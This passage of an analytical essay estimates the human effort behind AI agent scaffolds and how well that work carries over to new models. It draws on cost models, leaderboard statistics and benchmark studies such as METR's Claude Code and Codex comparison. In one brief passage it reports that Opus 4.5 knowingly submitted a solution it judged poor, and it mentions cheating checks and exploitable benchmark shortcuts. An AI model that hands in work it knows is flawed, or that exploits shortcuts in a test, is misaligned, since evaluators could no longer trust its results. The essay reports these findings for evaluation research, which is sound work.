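The starting date is also questionable, because the six people who had built SWE-bench already knew a lot about how models failed on it. The definition excludes the hours they spent building it, since building a benchmark is not elicitation, but another team of seven might have needed months to learn the same things.

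### What a software cost model can estimate

Software companies have had to put a price on reused code for decades. One of their standard tools is COCOMO II, a cost model described in the USC Center for Software Engineering's *COCOMO II Model Definition Manual* (2000). It converts reused code into an equivalent amount of new code, from which it then estimates the labour. The conversion depends on an adaptation factor:

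A = 0.4·D + 0.3·C + 0.3·I,

where D is the percentage of the design that the adopter changes and C is the percentage of the code. I is the effort of integrating and testing the reused code, as a percentage of what new code of the same size would need.

Suppose a team adopts a 10,000-line scaffold, changes 10% of the design and 20% of the code, and spends 50% of the usual integration effort fitting it into its own systems. Then A = 4 + 6 + 15 = 25%, so the 10,000 inherited lines count as 2,500 new ones. The figure rises if the team must spend time judging whether the code is suitable, or if the code is unfamiliar and hard to understand.

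All three inputs describe what the adopter does. The answer would still be 2,500 whether the original developers had spent 200 hours or 20,000 writing the same 10,000 lines. If the team changed nothing and integration took no work, the answer would be zero, however much work had gone into the original. So COCOMO II estimates the effort of porting, and it could help someone who wants to know the replacement cost of a public scaffold, but it can't recover the original developers' hours.

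It may also give poor estimates for porting scaffolds, because so much of the work on them goes into prompts. A team might test a prompt for a week and end up changing one sentence, which is close to 0% of the code and probably 0% of the design.

### Why a short program can represent a lot of work

One could try to estimate the original effort from the number of lines. If we assume for simplicity that a programmer finishes ten lines an hour, mini-SWE-agent's roughly 100 lines would have taken ten hours.

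That might be about right for typing the code, but the program's developers could choose such a simple design partly because others had already tried more complicated ones. Barbaste and colleagues trace the loop used in most current agents to ReAct. They credit the original SWE-agent with giving models special tools for viewing and editing files, which mini-SWE-agent doesn't have. Someone had to find out that newer models could manage without those tools, and a line count doesn't include that work.

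Barbaste and colleagues' own 90-line scaffold is an even clearer example. It implements ten of the 18 design recommendations they drew from studying about four million lines of source code from eleven coding agents and one program that manages such agents. At ten lines an hour, the scaffold would count as nine hours of work, even though someone who copies it benefits from the whole study.

Effort estimates based on line counts can therefore be far too low for a small scaffold written late in a field's development, and too high for a large commercial one, where much of the code handles menus, permissions and payment plans and doesn't affect benchmark scores.

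### Picking the best of many entries

So far the estimates have covered one scaffold at a time. Evaluators often choose a scaffold because it topped a public leaderboard, so they also benefit from the work of the teams that lost. If ten teams each try a different design and an evaluator downloads the best, the evaluator has avoided nine worse designs without spending any time on them.

It seems inconsistent to leave out the hours spent on the nine losing entries, since a single team that tried the same ten designs would have logged all ten as its own effort. But the definition of inherited effort covers work that the evaluation reuses, and the evaluation does not run the losers' code. It reuses only the knowledge that those entries did worse. A strict count would probably exclude the losing entries, but then two evaluations with the same stock could have very different amounts of searching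 behind them.

We can roughly estimate how much the search adds by assuming that the entries' scores are independent draws from the same normal distribution. On average, the best of 10 entries will then beat the mean by about 1.54 standard deviations, and the best of 100 by about 2.51.

For example, suppose entries score 50% on average, with a standard deviation of 4 points. The best of 10 entries would then score about 56% on average, and the best of 100 about 60%. If each entry took 40 hours, 10 entries would take 400 hours and 100 would take 4,000. The extra 3,600 hours would raise the best score by about four points. Total hours grow in proportion to the number of entries, but the benefit of picking the winner grows much more slowly, so counting all the community's hours would exaggerate how much one evaluation gained from that work.

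Real entries gain less than this because they are not independent. If 100 entries consisted of ten designs with nine near-copies of each, the best would lead the mean by little more than the best of ten. More generally, if the scores of any two entries have a correlation of ρ, the expected lead shrinks to

√(1 − ρ) · m(n) standard deviations.

With a correlation of 0.75, the lead is halved, to about 0.77 for ten entries and 1.25 for 100. This happens because a shared idea raises or lowers all the entries together, and choosing among them cannot improve on what they have in common. (The standard deviation here is the uncertainty about one entry's score before anyone has run it. The spread of scores on an actual leaderboard is already smaller, because it leaves out the shared part, and needs no second correction.)

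Coding agents seem to have a lot in common. Barbaste and colleagues found imitation between rival products, and none of the eleven agents in their study finds code by vector embeddings, a popular method of searching by meaning. They rely on plain text search and similar tools instead. Every team may have tested embeddings and rejected them, or most may have copied the few that did. The source code would look the same in both cases, but separate testing by every team would have taken many more hours.

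Part of the winner's lead is also luck. If chance accounts for half the variance between the scores, the best of ten entries in the example would still appear to lead by about six points, but only about three would remain in a rerun. An evaluator who inherits a leaderboard winner should expect it to score somewhat lower than published.

### Five scaffolds with the same model

*ReCreate* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the results of five of the best open-source agents on SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task version of SWE-bench. The agents came from several teams and all used GPT-4o, now an old model, but their scaffolds had different prompts, tools and ways of working.

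The model solved 147 tasks with the best of the five scaffolds and between 102 and 119 with each of the other four. It solved 184 tasks with at least one scaffold, but only 52 with all five. So with the best scaffold it missed 37 tasks that it solved with at least one of the others.

Hao and colleagues conclude that scaffolds designed by people leave much of a model's ability unused. They have a reason to favour that conclusion, since their paper presents an automated system for building scaffolds. The comparison also doesn't include repeated runs of the same scaffold, so it is unclear how much of the difference is due to chance.

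Chance alone could produce a gap of this size. For example, an agent that always solves 97 of the tasks, has an even chance on another 100 and never solves the rest would average 147 tasks per run. Over five runs, it would solve about 97 of the 100 uncertain tasks at least once, for a combined total of about 194, without any change to the scaffold. Liu and Han found that rerunning an agent changed as many outcomes as switching scaffolds, which makes this explanation more plausible, although they tested newer models on harder tasks. The best scaffold's lead of 28 tasks is better evidence of a real difference, since it is probably too large to be due to luck.

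An evaluator also could not score 184 just by downloading all five scaffolds. Each agent proposes its own repair, and the evaluator would have to pick the right one for each task without seeing the benchmark's hidden tests. Using one scaffold for every task gives 147. With a good method of choosing between repairs, the evaluator would score somewhere between 147 and 184, but developing that method would take additional hours.

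People rarely keep complete records of their failed ideas, so the losing designs may become easier to count if automated systems do more of this searching. Hao and colleagues' system saves each version of the scaffold in a numbered folder, along with the changes and statistics. They report that a single round of designing agents with ADAS, an earlier system of this kind, cost about $500 for only 20 tasks.

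### Spending in the AI Cyber Challenge

Large public competitions leave better records than most software projects, and DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge is among the best documented. DARPA, the American military's research agency, ran it from 2023 to 2025 and required teams to build systems that find and repair security flaws in open-source software without human help. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) studied the final in *SoK*, using the finalists' code, the organisers' database and discussions with every finalist team.

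Forty-two teams entered, and a semifinal reduced them to seven. In the August 2025 final, the seven systems ran for about 143 hours on 53 software projects. The organisers gave each team $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of language model credit, a total of $135,000 per team and $945,000 for all seven.

These numbers are unusually firm, but they cover only the final and are upper limits on what teams could use in it. They exclude wages, which were almost certainly the larger cost. At $100 an hour, $135,000 would pay one engineer for about eight months, and the competition lasted two years. More than 100 organisations took part in some way, but that count doesn't measure how much work each one did.

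The finalists' hours are also hard to estimate from their designs. Shellphish, a team of academics, built a system with 53 components and covered more techniques than any other team. The team called All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain used a simple architecture and had AI tools write over 90% of its code. It finished fourth, one place ahead of Shellphish. An estimate based on lines of code or number of components would miss most of the differences between the two projects. No fixed rate of lines per hour makes sense for a codebase that AI mostly wrote.

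Adding the seven projects together would double-count shared work, as described earlier. Five of the seven used LiteLLM, the library that mini-SWE-agent also depends on, and most built on the same public tools for fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of unusual inputs until one makes it crash. A total for the competition should count each of these tools once, if at all. Most of the fuzzing tools are ordinary security software that existed before language models were any good at this kind of work, so they are more like bash than like a scaffold.

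The question of how to count losing teams comes up again with the 35 eliminated in the semifinal. Someone who adopts Team Atlanta's winning system is picking the best of 42 entries, which would beat the average by about 2.2 standard deviations under the equal-and-independent assumption. The eliminated teams also helped improve the rules, a contribution the formula leaves out. The semifinal exposed problems such as a requirement that put teams good at repairing flaws but bad at finding them at a disadvantage, and the organisers corrected this for the final.

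Unlike most individual entrants to a leaderboard, Team Atlanta also combined many independent methods in one system, including eight agents for writing repairs, and kept any technique that found something the others missed. This works well for finding flaws because an input that crashes the program proves a flaw exists, whichever method produced it. In terms of the SWE-bench comparison, a team with a reliable check can get close to the combined total of 184 instead of being limited to the best single result of 147.

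### What published papers leave out

Even a good estimate of the hours behind SWE-agent is useful only if readers know which evaluations used it. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) audited academic papers that test language models in medicine, law, coding, education and other fields. The audit identified 18,574 papers from 2022 to early 2026 and could examine the full text of 4,766. A language model extracted the details, so some entries will be wrong.

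| Detail | Share of full-text papers that report it, where it applies |
|---|---|
| Prompting strategy | 71.9% |
| Whether the model's reasoning mode was on | 21.2% |
| Date of the evaluation | 18.4% |
| Whether the model had tools | 5.6% |
| Every setting that applied | 1.2% |

The last row represents 36 of 3,052 papers. The share of papers that reported everything rose from 0.6% in 2023 to 3.0% in 2026. It is somewhat higher for coding (2.4%) than for the full sample, and none of the 705 education papers reported everything.

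The figure for tools probably makes the problem look worse than it is. In many of these papers, the researchers presumably questioned a chatbot that had no tools and did not think to mention it. The full texts are also not a random sample, since half are about medicine. Papers that introduce or compare agents are likely to describe their scaffolds in more detail, because the scaffold is part of their subject.

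If researchers often omit whether the model had tools at all, they are unlikely to trace where the tools came from. Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item reporting checklist, VERSIO-AI, that would fill some of the gaps. Its items include the exact model version, the tools, the scaffolding and the prompting strategy. None of the items covers hours of work, and scaffolding is not among the three they want journals to require.

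The scaffold's name and version would be the most useful of these details for anyone adding up inherited work. Without them, a reader cannot tell whether several papers used the same scaffold, and may count its hours more than once.

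## Whether inherited work keeps its value on a new model

Even with an exact record of the hours that went into SWE-agent, a reader would not know how many of them still help a model released two years later. The earlier example used an invented rate, assuming that 30% of a scaffold's useful hours lose their value with each new version. Several studies have now run one scaffold with many models, or one model in many scaffolds. They did not record hours, so they can only show whether old work still raises the score.

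### Why some parts last longer than others

Work specific to the task usually keeps its value longer than work specific to the model. Once a team gets an old software project to install correctly for SWE-bench, it has solved that problem for every model it tests later. Scoring fixes are similar. In the test described below, METR found that its scoring code rejected some correct answers because they contained spaces or line breaks, and fixing this would help any later model that formats its answers the same way.

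A prompt written to work around an old model's faults can lose its value on a newer model, and it can also do harm. For example, a newer model that already checks its work may follow an instruction to check everything three times and run out of tokens.

A scaffold's code can also fail on a new model. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents six days to answer research questions from unpublished machine learning papers. They chose the open-source scaffold OpenClaw because it works with models from different companies. In an early pilot, OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex could not use OpenClaw effectively, so the researchers switched to Claude Opus 4.8. GPT-5.3 Codex probably did not lack general ability, since *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that it solved 38 of 39 tasks in reproducing published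 research when it ran in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold.

With Opus 4.8, OpenClaw's loop crashed the session because it conflicted with the cryptographic signatures that Anthropic attaches to its models' reasoning. Kirgis and colleagues changed the scaffold so that it restarted the agent with a short summary of the error. The agent restarted 14 times in one run and five times in the other, and lost some of its accumulated context each time.

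Published results probably make scaffolds look more portable than they are, because when a model and a scaffold work badly together, evaluators can change one of them and report only the pair that worked. Kirgis and colleagues disclosed that they had switched models, but other teams may not disclose such changes.

### Prompt wording and agent structure

An agent's structure might carry over to a new model better than the wording of its prompts, since the widely used ReAct loop is older than every model in this section. An evaluator could test how well wording carries over by running the same prompt, with the same tools, on successive versions of a model.

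Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026) ran the closest experiment in *DCAS*. They fine-tuned two versions of Qwen3-Coder-30B, an open model, on transcripts of another model working in Claude Code. One version was trained only on the planning stage of each transcript, the other on both planning and execution. They then ran the original model and both fine-tuned versions in the same release of Claude Code on SWE-bench Verified, with and without a prompt that asked for a plan of at most eight steps before any code changes.

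| Version of the model | Without the planning prompt | With it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 42.8% | 48.2% | +5.4 |
| Fine-tuned on planning only | 53.8% | 53.2% | −0.6 |
| Fine-tuned on planning and execution | 52.8% | 55.8% | +3.0 |

The prompt helped the original model but did not help the version trained only on planning. Thangarajah and colleagues think this version had learned good planning habits but not how to follow a written plan. The smaller differences could easily be due to chance, since 3 points is only 15 of the 500 tasks.

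These "new versions" are also unusual because their training targeted the skill that the prompt supplied. An ordinary new release might leave the prompt's value almost unchanged. The experiment also can't fully separate the effects of the prompt's wording and structure, because the prompt adds a planning stage in which the agent can explore the code.

### METR's test of Claude Code and Codex

In February 2026, METR tested whether its scaffolds had fallen behind the model developers' scaffolds. Anthropic and OpenAI have optimized Claude Code and Codex for their own models, with much more elaborate prompts than METR uses. METR's ReAct and Triframe are general scaffolds, not tuned to any model family.

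METR had already measured the time horizons of Claude Opus 4.5 in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe. To compare scaffolds, it ran Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex. It used existing versions of Claude Code and Codex for the Inspect framework, and added retries for requests that timed out and messages about the remaining token budget. Where Claude Code or Codex did much worse than the earlier scaffold, METR read transcripts to look for technical faults and corrected the scores where necessary. It also checked all runs for cheating.

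METR compared the results with a bootstrap, drawing many random samples from the results and recalculating the time horizons for each. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. METR's earlier trials of Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4, and of Codex with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, had not shown major improvements either.

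METR considered whether the new scaffolds had needed more tokens. The limit had been 8 million tokens per attempt for Opus 4.5 and 16 million for GPT-5, whichever scaffold they used. Opus's results in Claude Code had not clearly levelled off by 8 million, so METR repeated that measurement with a limit of 32 million, and the time horizon barely changed.

The choice of GPT-5 over GPT-5-Codex creates a bigger uncertainty, because GPT-5-Codex might use the Codex scaffold much better. METR doubted that switching to it would more than double the time horizon, but even a smaller improvement could matter. METR also thought that small changes to both scaffolds, such as telling the agent not to give up early, might help moderately.

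The transcripts suggest why extensive commercial work on these scaffolds made little difference. GPT-5 in Codex often finished by offering more help, though no user was present. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code made a four-step plan, realised at the last step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. People mostly use these scaffolds interactively and often check the agent's work, but no one does either in METR's tasks. Features that help a programmer working interactively may therefore add nothing to an agent's evaluation score.

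The results also bear on how long METR's own work stays useful. Triframe dates from the time of o1-preview, a 2024 model, but it still compared well with Codex when both ran GPT-5. It worked less well than ReAct with Opus 4.5. METR considers Triframe suited to reasoning models in general, but Opus 4.5 can also reason before it acts, so that doesn't fully explain the difference.

### Claude Code on CORE-Bench

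Claude Code looks much stronger in Gundlach and colleagues' comparison of scaffolds, where Claude models did exceptionally well with it on CORE-Bench Hard. That benchmark asks agents to reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data.

The data come from the HAL leaderboard and cover 18 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and DeepSeek. HAL usually ran each model in a scaffold made for the benchmark and in a general-purpose one. To estimate how much scaffolds and models matter, Gundlach and colleagues converted each accuracy p to its log-odds,

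ln(p/(1 − p)),

which gives more weight to a one-point gain near 0% or 100% than to one near 50%. They then ran a regression to predict this number from the benchmark and the logarithm of the running cost, which together explained about 52% of the variation. Adding the identity of the scaffold improved the prediction more than adding the identity of the model.

That does not show that scaffolds generally matter more than models. If the data had included weaker models, differences between models would have explained more. Most scaffolds also ran on only one benchmark, so the regression could only partly separate the effect of a good scaffold from that of an easy benchmark. Gundlach and colleagues entered the benchmarks into the regression first to reduce this problem.

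HAL's results for individual pairings of model and scaffold are more useful for judging inherited work. On GAIA, a benchmark of general assistant tasks such as web research and reading files, switching from HAL's general scaffold to HF Open Deep Research improved some models' accuracy and reduced others'. On ScienceAgentBench, the specialised scaffold consistently made models more accurate and cheaper to run. SWE-agent, which may have thousands of hours of work behind it, lowered some models' scores compared with HAL's general scaffold on the benchmark where both were tested.

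The conflict with METR's result may come from the different baselines, though the tasks also differed. METR compared Claude Code with scaffolds that its own engineers had long used and revised, while Gundlach and colleagues compared it mainly with HAL's general scaffold and CORE-Agent, the scaffold made for CORE-Bench. Claude Code could beat a weak alternative and still only tie with a strong one.

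Nadgir and colleagues found errors in 15 of CORE-Bench Hard's tasks and exploitable shortcuts in 20. They corrected or removed these, added ten new tasks and tested several scaffolds on the resulting set of 39. The counts below are calculated from their percentages.

| Model | CORE-Agent | OpenCode | The model developer's own scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 32 | 32 | 35 (Claude Code) |
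| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39 | 32 | 36 (Claude Code) |
| GPT-5.4 | 20 | 33 | 37 (Codex) |

Claude Code solved three more tasks than CORE-Agent with Opus 4.5 and three fewer with Opus 4.6. Differences this small could be chance, and the runs did not all use the same reasoning settings. The gap of 17 tasks between CORE-Agent and Codex with GPT-5.4 is much too large to dismiss as chance, and both runs used the same reasoning setting. An evaluator who inherited CORE-Agent would have got a perfect score with one model and about half marks with another, although the scaffold's developers had put in the same hours.

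### Three scaffolds and five models on GAIA

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran a more controlled comparison and registered the hypotheses before collecting data. The five models were Claude Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5.5. Each had three attempts at 139 GAIA questions in each of three scaffolds:

- ReAct, in the version that comes with Inspect's GAIA benchmark.
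- Planner-Actor-Rater, in which one role divides up the task, another carries out the steps and another reviews the work.
- Planner-then-executor, in which the model writes a complete plan and then carries it out from a fresh prompt.

The largest gap was with Opus 4.7 on the harder (Level 2) questions. It answered 56% correctly in ReAct and 84% in Planner-Actor-Rater, a difference of 28 points. That figure excludes runs in which Anthropic's interface returned an error code that its own software library could not read. If those runs count as failures, the gap is 14 points.

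Neither figure is clearly right. Counting the affected runs attributes Anthropic's defect to the scaffold. Leaving them out could skew the result, because the questions on which the agent used the faulty web tool may have been harder or easier than the rest.

The scaffolds also had different tools. The ReAct agent had a web browser but no text editor, while the two planning scaffolds had web search and an editor. Starace therefore considers comparing the planning scaffolds with each other the cleanest test of structure. In a regression across both difficulty levels, the two had almost the same advantage over ReAct with Opus, 1.20 and 1.29 in log-odds. How the planning was arranged may have mattered little, and much of the 28-point gap could have come from the tools.

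Starace predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffold. With the affected runs left out, this held for the Claude models at Level 1, where the gap between the best and worst scaffold was 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. At Level 2 the gaps were 26, 22 and 28. Stronger models may need less help from a scaffold on easy tasks but still benefit as much as weaker models on hard ones.

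On the same Level 2 questions, Planner-Actor-Rater beat ReAct by 19 to 28 points with the Claude models. With Gemini and GPT-5.5 the advantage was about 6 and 2 points, which could be chance. In METR's preliminary results, by contrast, Triframe suited GPT-5 and ReAct suited Opus 4.5. Starace modelled Planner-Actor-Rater on Triframe, but the two differ in important ways. Starace also switched off reasoning for every model, which may have made a separate planner more valuable. Still, a team that used METR's result to choose a scaffold for Opus would have picked ReAct, the worst of the three on Starace's Level 2 questions.

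A scaffold's structure does not always carry over well to another model. Gemini answered 84% of the Level 1 questions correctly with the planner-then-executor scaffold. Haiku answered 23% correctly with the same scaffold, about 23 points below its result with its best scaffold. Starace warns against assuming that a finding about a scaffold will hold for another family of models.

### The narrowing spread on SWE-bench Verified

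Scaffolds seem to matter less for newer models in published results on SWE-bench Verified. In Guo and colleagues' collection, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored between 33.6% and 53.6% across six scaffolds, a spread of 20 points. Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 scored between 73.2% and 77.6% across three scaffolds, a spread of 4.4 points. One would expect this narrowing if better models needed less help.

A ceiling on the benchmark could also narrow the gap between scaffolds, but the Opus scores still had some room to rise. Later models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, reached 82.6% and 82.0% with the tiny mini-SWE-agent scaffold. Converting the scores to odds partly corrects for a ceiling effect, and the gap still narrowed. The best scaffold's odds of solving a task were about 2.3 times the worst's with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 1.3 times with the Opus models. A ceiling at 100% would therefore not explain the narrowing,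 though a lower one might explain part of it.

A simpler explanation for much of it is that the ranges mix different models. The 33.6% result appears to come from the original June 2024 release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while the others, where the version is known, come from the October release. Without the June result, the range is 49.0% to 53.6%, and that 4.6-point spread is almost the same as the spread for Opus. The Opus range also combines one result from Opus 4 with two from Opus 4.5. Guo and colleagues caution that their collection is not a controlled experiment.

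Following the same pair of scaffolds across models gives a fairer comparison.

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | SWE-agent with tools | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.8% | 63.2% | Not listed |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.9% | 72.4% | 70.4% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 67.6% | 73.2% | Not listed |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.8% | Not listed | 77.6% |

SWE-agent's lead over mini-SWE-agent shrinks from 10.4 points to 7.5 and then 5.6, and also shrinks when measured in odds. OpenHands' lead falls from 5.5 points to 0.8. These declines are better, though still weak, evidence that newer models benefit less from elaborate scaffolds. Each lead has a standard error of roughly three points if the runs are independent, and reasoning settings varied. With less reasoning, Opus 4.5 scored 74.4% in mini-SWE-agent, which would put OpenHands 3.2 points ahead instead of 0.8.

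On Terminal-Bench 2.0, scaffolds still make a large difference. Among the 20 models that Guo and colleagues found with results in at least three scaffolds, the median gap between a model's best and worst result was 13.6 points. Claude Opus 4.6 ranged from 58.0% in Claude Code to 76.4% in Meta-Harness, and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 59.4% in Google's own Gemini CLI to 80.2% in TongAgents. Some developers may have tuned their scaffolds on these public tasks, as the AHE researchers did, so part of the gap could come from overfitting. But Opus 4.6 scored lowest here in Claude Code, the scaffold that did so well on CORE-Bench Hard.

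### Scaffold work that moves into the model

A model can also learn to depend on a scaffold. Developers often fine-tune open models on transcripts of successful coding runs, and most public collections of these transcripts come from the OpenHands scaffold. A model trained on them learns how OpenHands divides up work, calls tools and recovers from errors.

Thangarajah and colleagues tested four fine-tuned models and their two base models in four scaffolds. SWE-Lego and Nebius were fine-tuned on OpenHands transcripts, while the other two were trained with different methods. The table gives each model's score on SWE-bench Verified. Brackets show the change from the base model in the same scaffold.

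| Fine-tuned model | OpenHands | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Lego | 52.6% (+23.6) | 44.2% (+21.0) | 8.4% (−10.0) | 37.6% (+29.6) |
| Nebius | 49.7% (+24.5) | 46.0% (+19.2) | 35.8% (+8.2) | 20.4% (+6.4) |
| SERA | 54.2% (+25.2) | 33.4% (+10.2) | 35.8% (+17.4) | 26.4% (+18.4) |
| Nex-N1 | 50.5% (+21.5) | 50.8% (+27.6) | 26.2% (+7.8) | 15.6% (+7.6) |

Nebius lost 29 points when it moved from OpenHands to mini-SWE-agent. SWE-Lego did worst in OpenCode, which could not read the format of most of its tool calls.

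Thangarajah and colleagues attribute these losses to the training because the base models' scores varied by fewer points. But the base models scored so low that they had fewer points to lose. The base model behind SWE-Lego fell from 29.0% in OpenHands to 8.0% in mini-SWE-agent, a larger proportional drop than SWE-Lego's. The changes in brackets are more informative, and show that training improved the score in 15 of the 16 cases, but often by much less outside OpenHands.

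Their own fine-tuned model shows a similar pattern. Training on 576 successful Claude Code transcripts, which included both planning and execution, raised its score by 10.0 points in Claude Code but only 1.6 in OpenCode and 3.8 in mini-SWE-agent. None of these tests used a planning prompt. They attribute the benefit mainly to learned planning, but acknowledge that general practice on successful coding tasks may also have helped.

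Training a model on transcripts from a scaffold can hide the scaffold work from a count of hours. Suppose a developer spends 200 hours on a planning stage, trains its next model on the resulting transcripts and then deletes the stage. An evaluator of the new model would see a simpler scaffold with 200 fewer hours behind it, even though the agent still benefits from that work. A formula for value loss would also miss this benefit if it treated those hours as having lost their value. If the evaluator then moved the model to another scaffold, some of the benefit might be lost.

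### Why one rate of loss will not fit

The amount of value inherited work loses on a new model varies widely, so one example can't establish a general rate such as 30% per version. SWE-agent's lead over mini-SWE-agent fell by 28% between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4. The planning prompt lost at least 100% of its value when Qwen3-Coder-30B learned to plan from transcripts. CORE-Agent's loss would be less than zero, because it went from three tasks behind Claude Code to three ahead when Opus 4.6 replaced Opus 4.5.

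A fixed rate also assumes that lost value never comes back, but a scaffold that fails completely with a new model can recover after a small repair. SERA and Nex-N1 at first could not run in Claude Code because its output limit conflicted with the models' context length. After Thangarajah and colleagues adjusted the context length, Nex-N1 solved slightly more tasks in Claude Code than in OpenHands. An estimate made before that fix would have counted the hours spent building Claude Code as worth nothing for that model.
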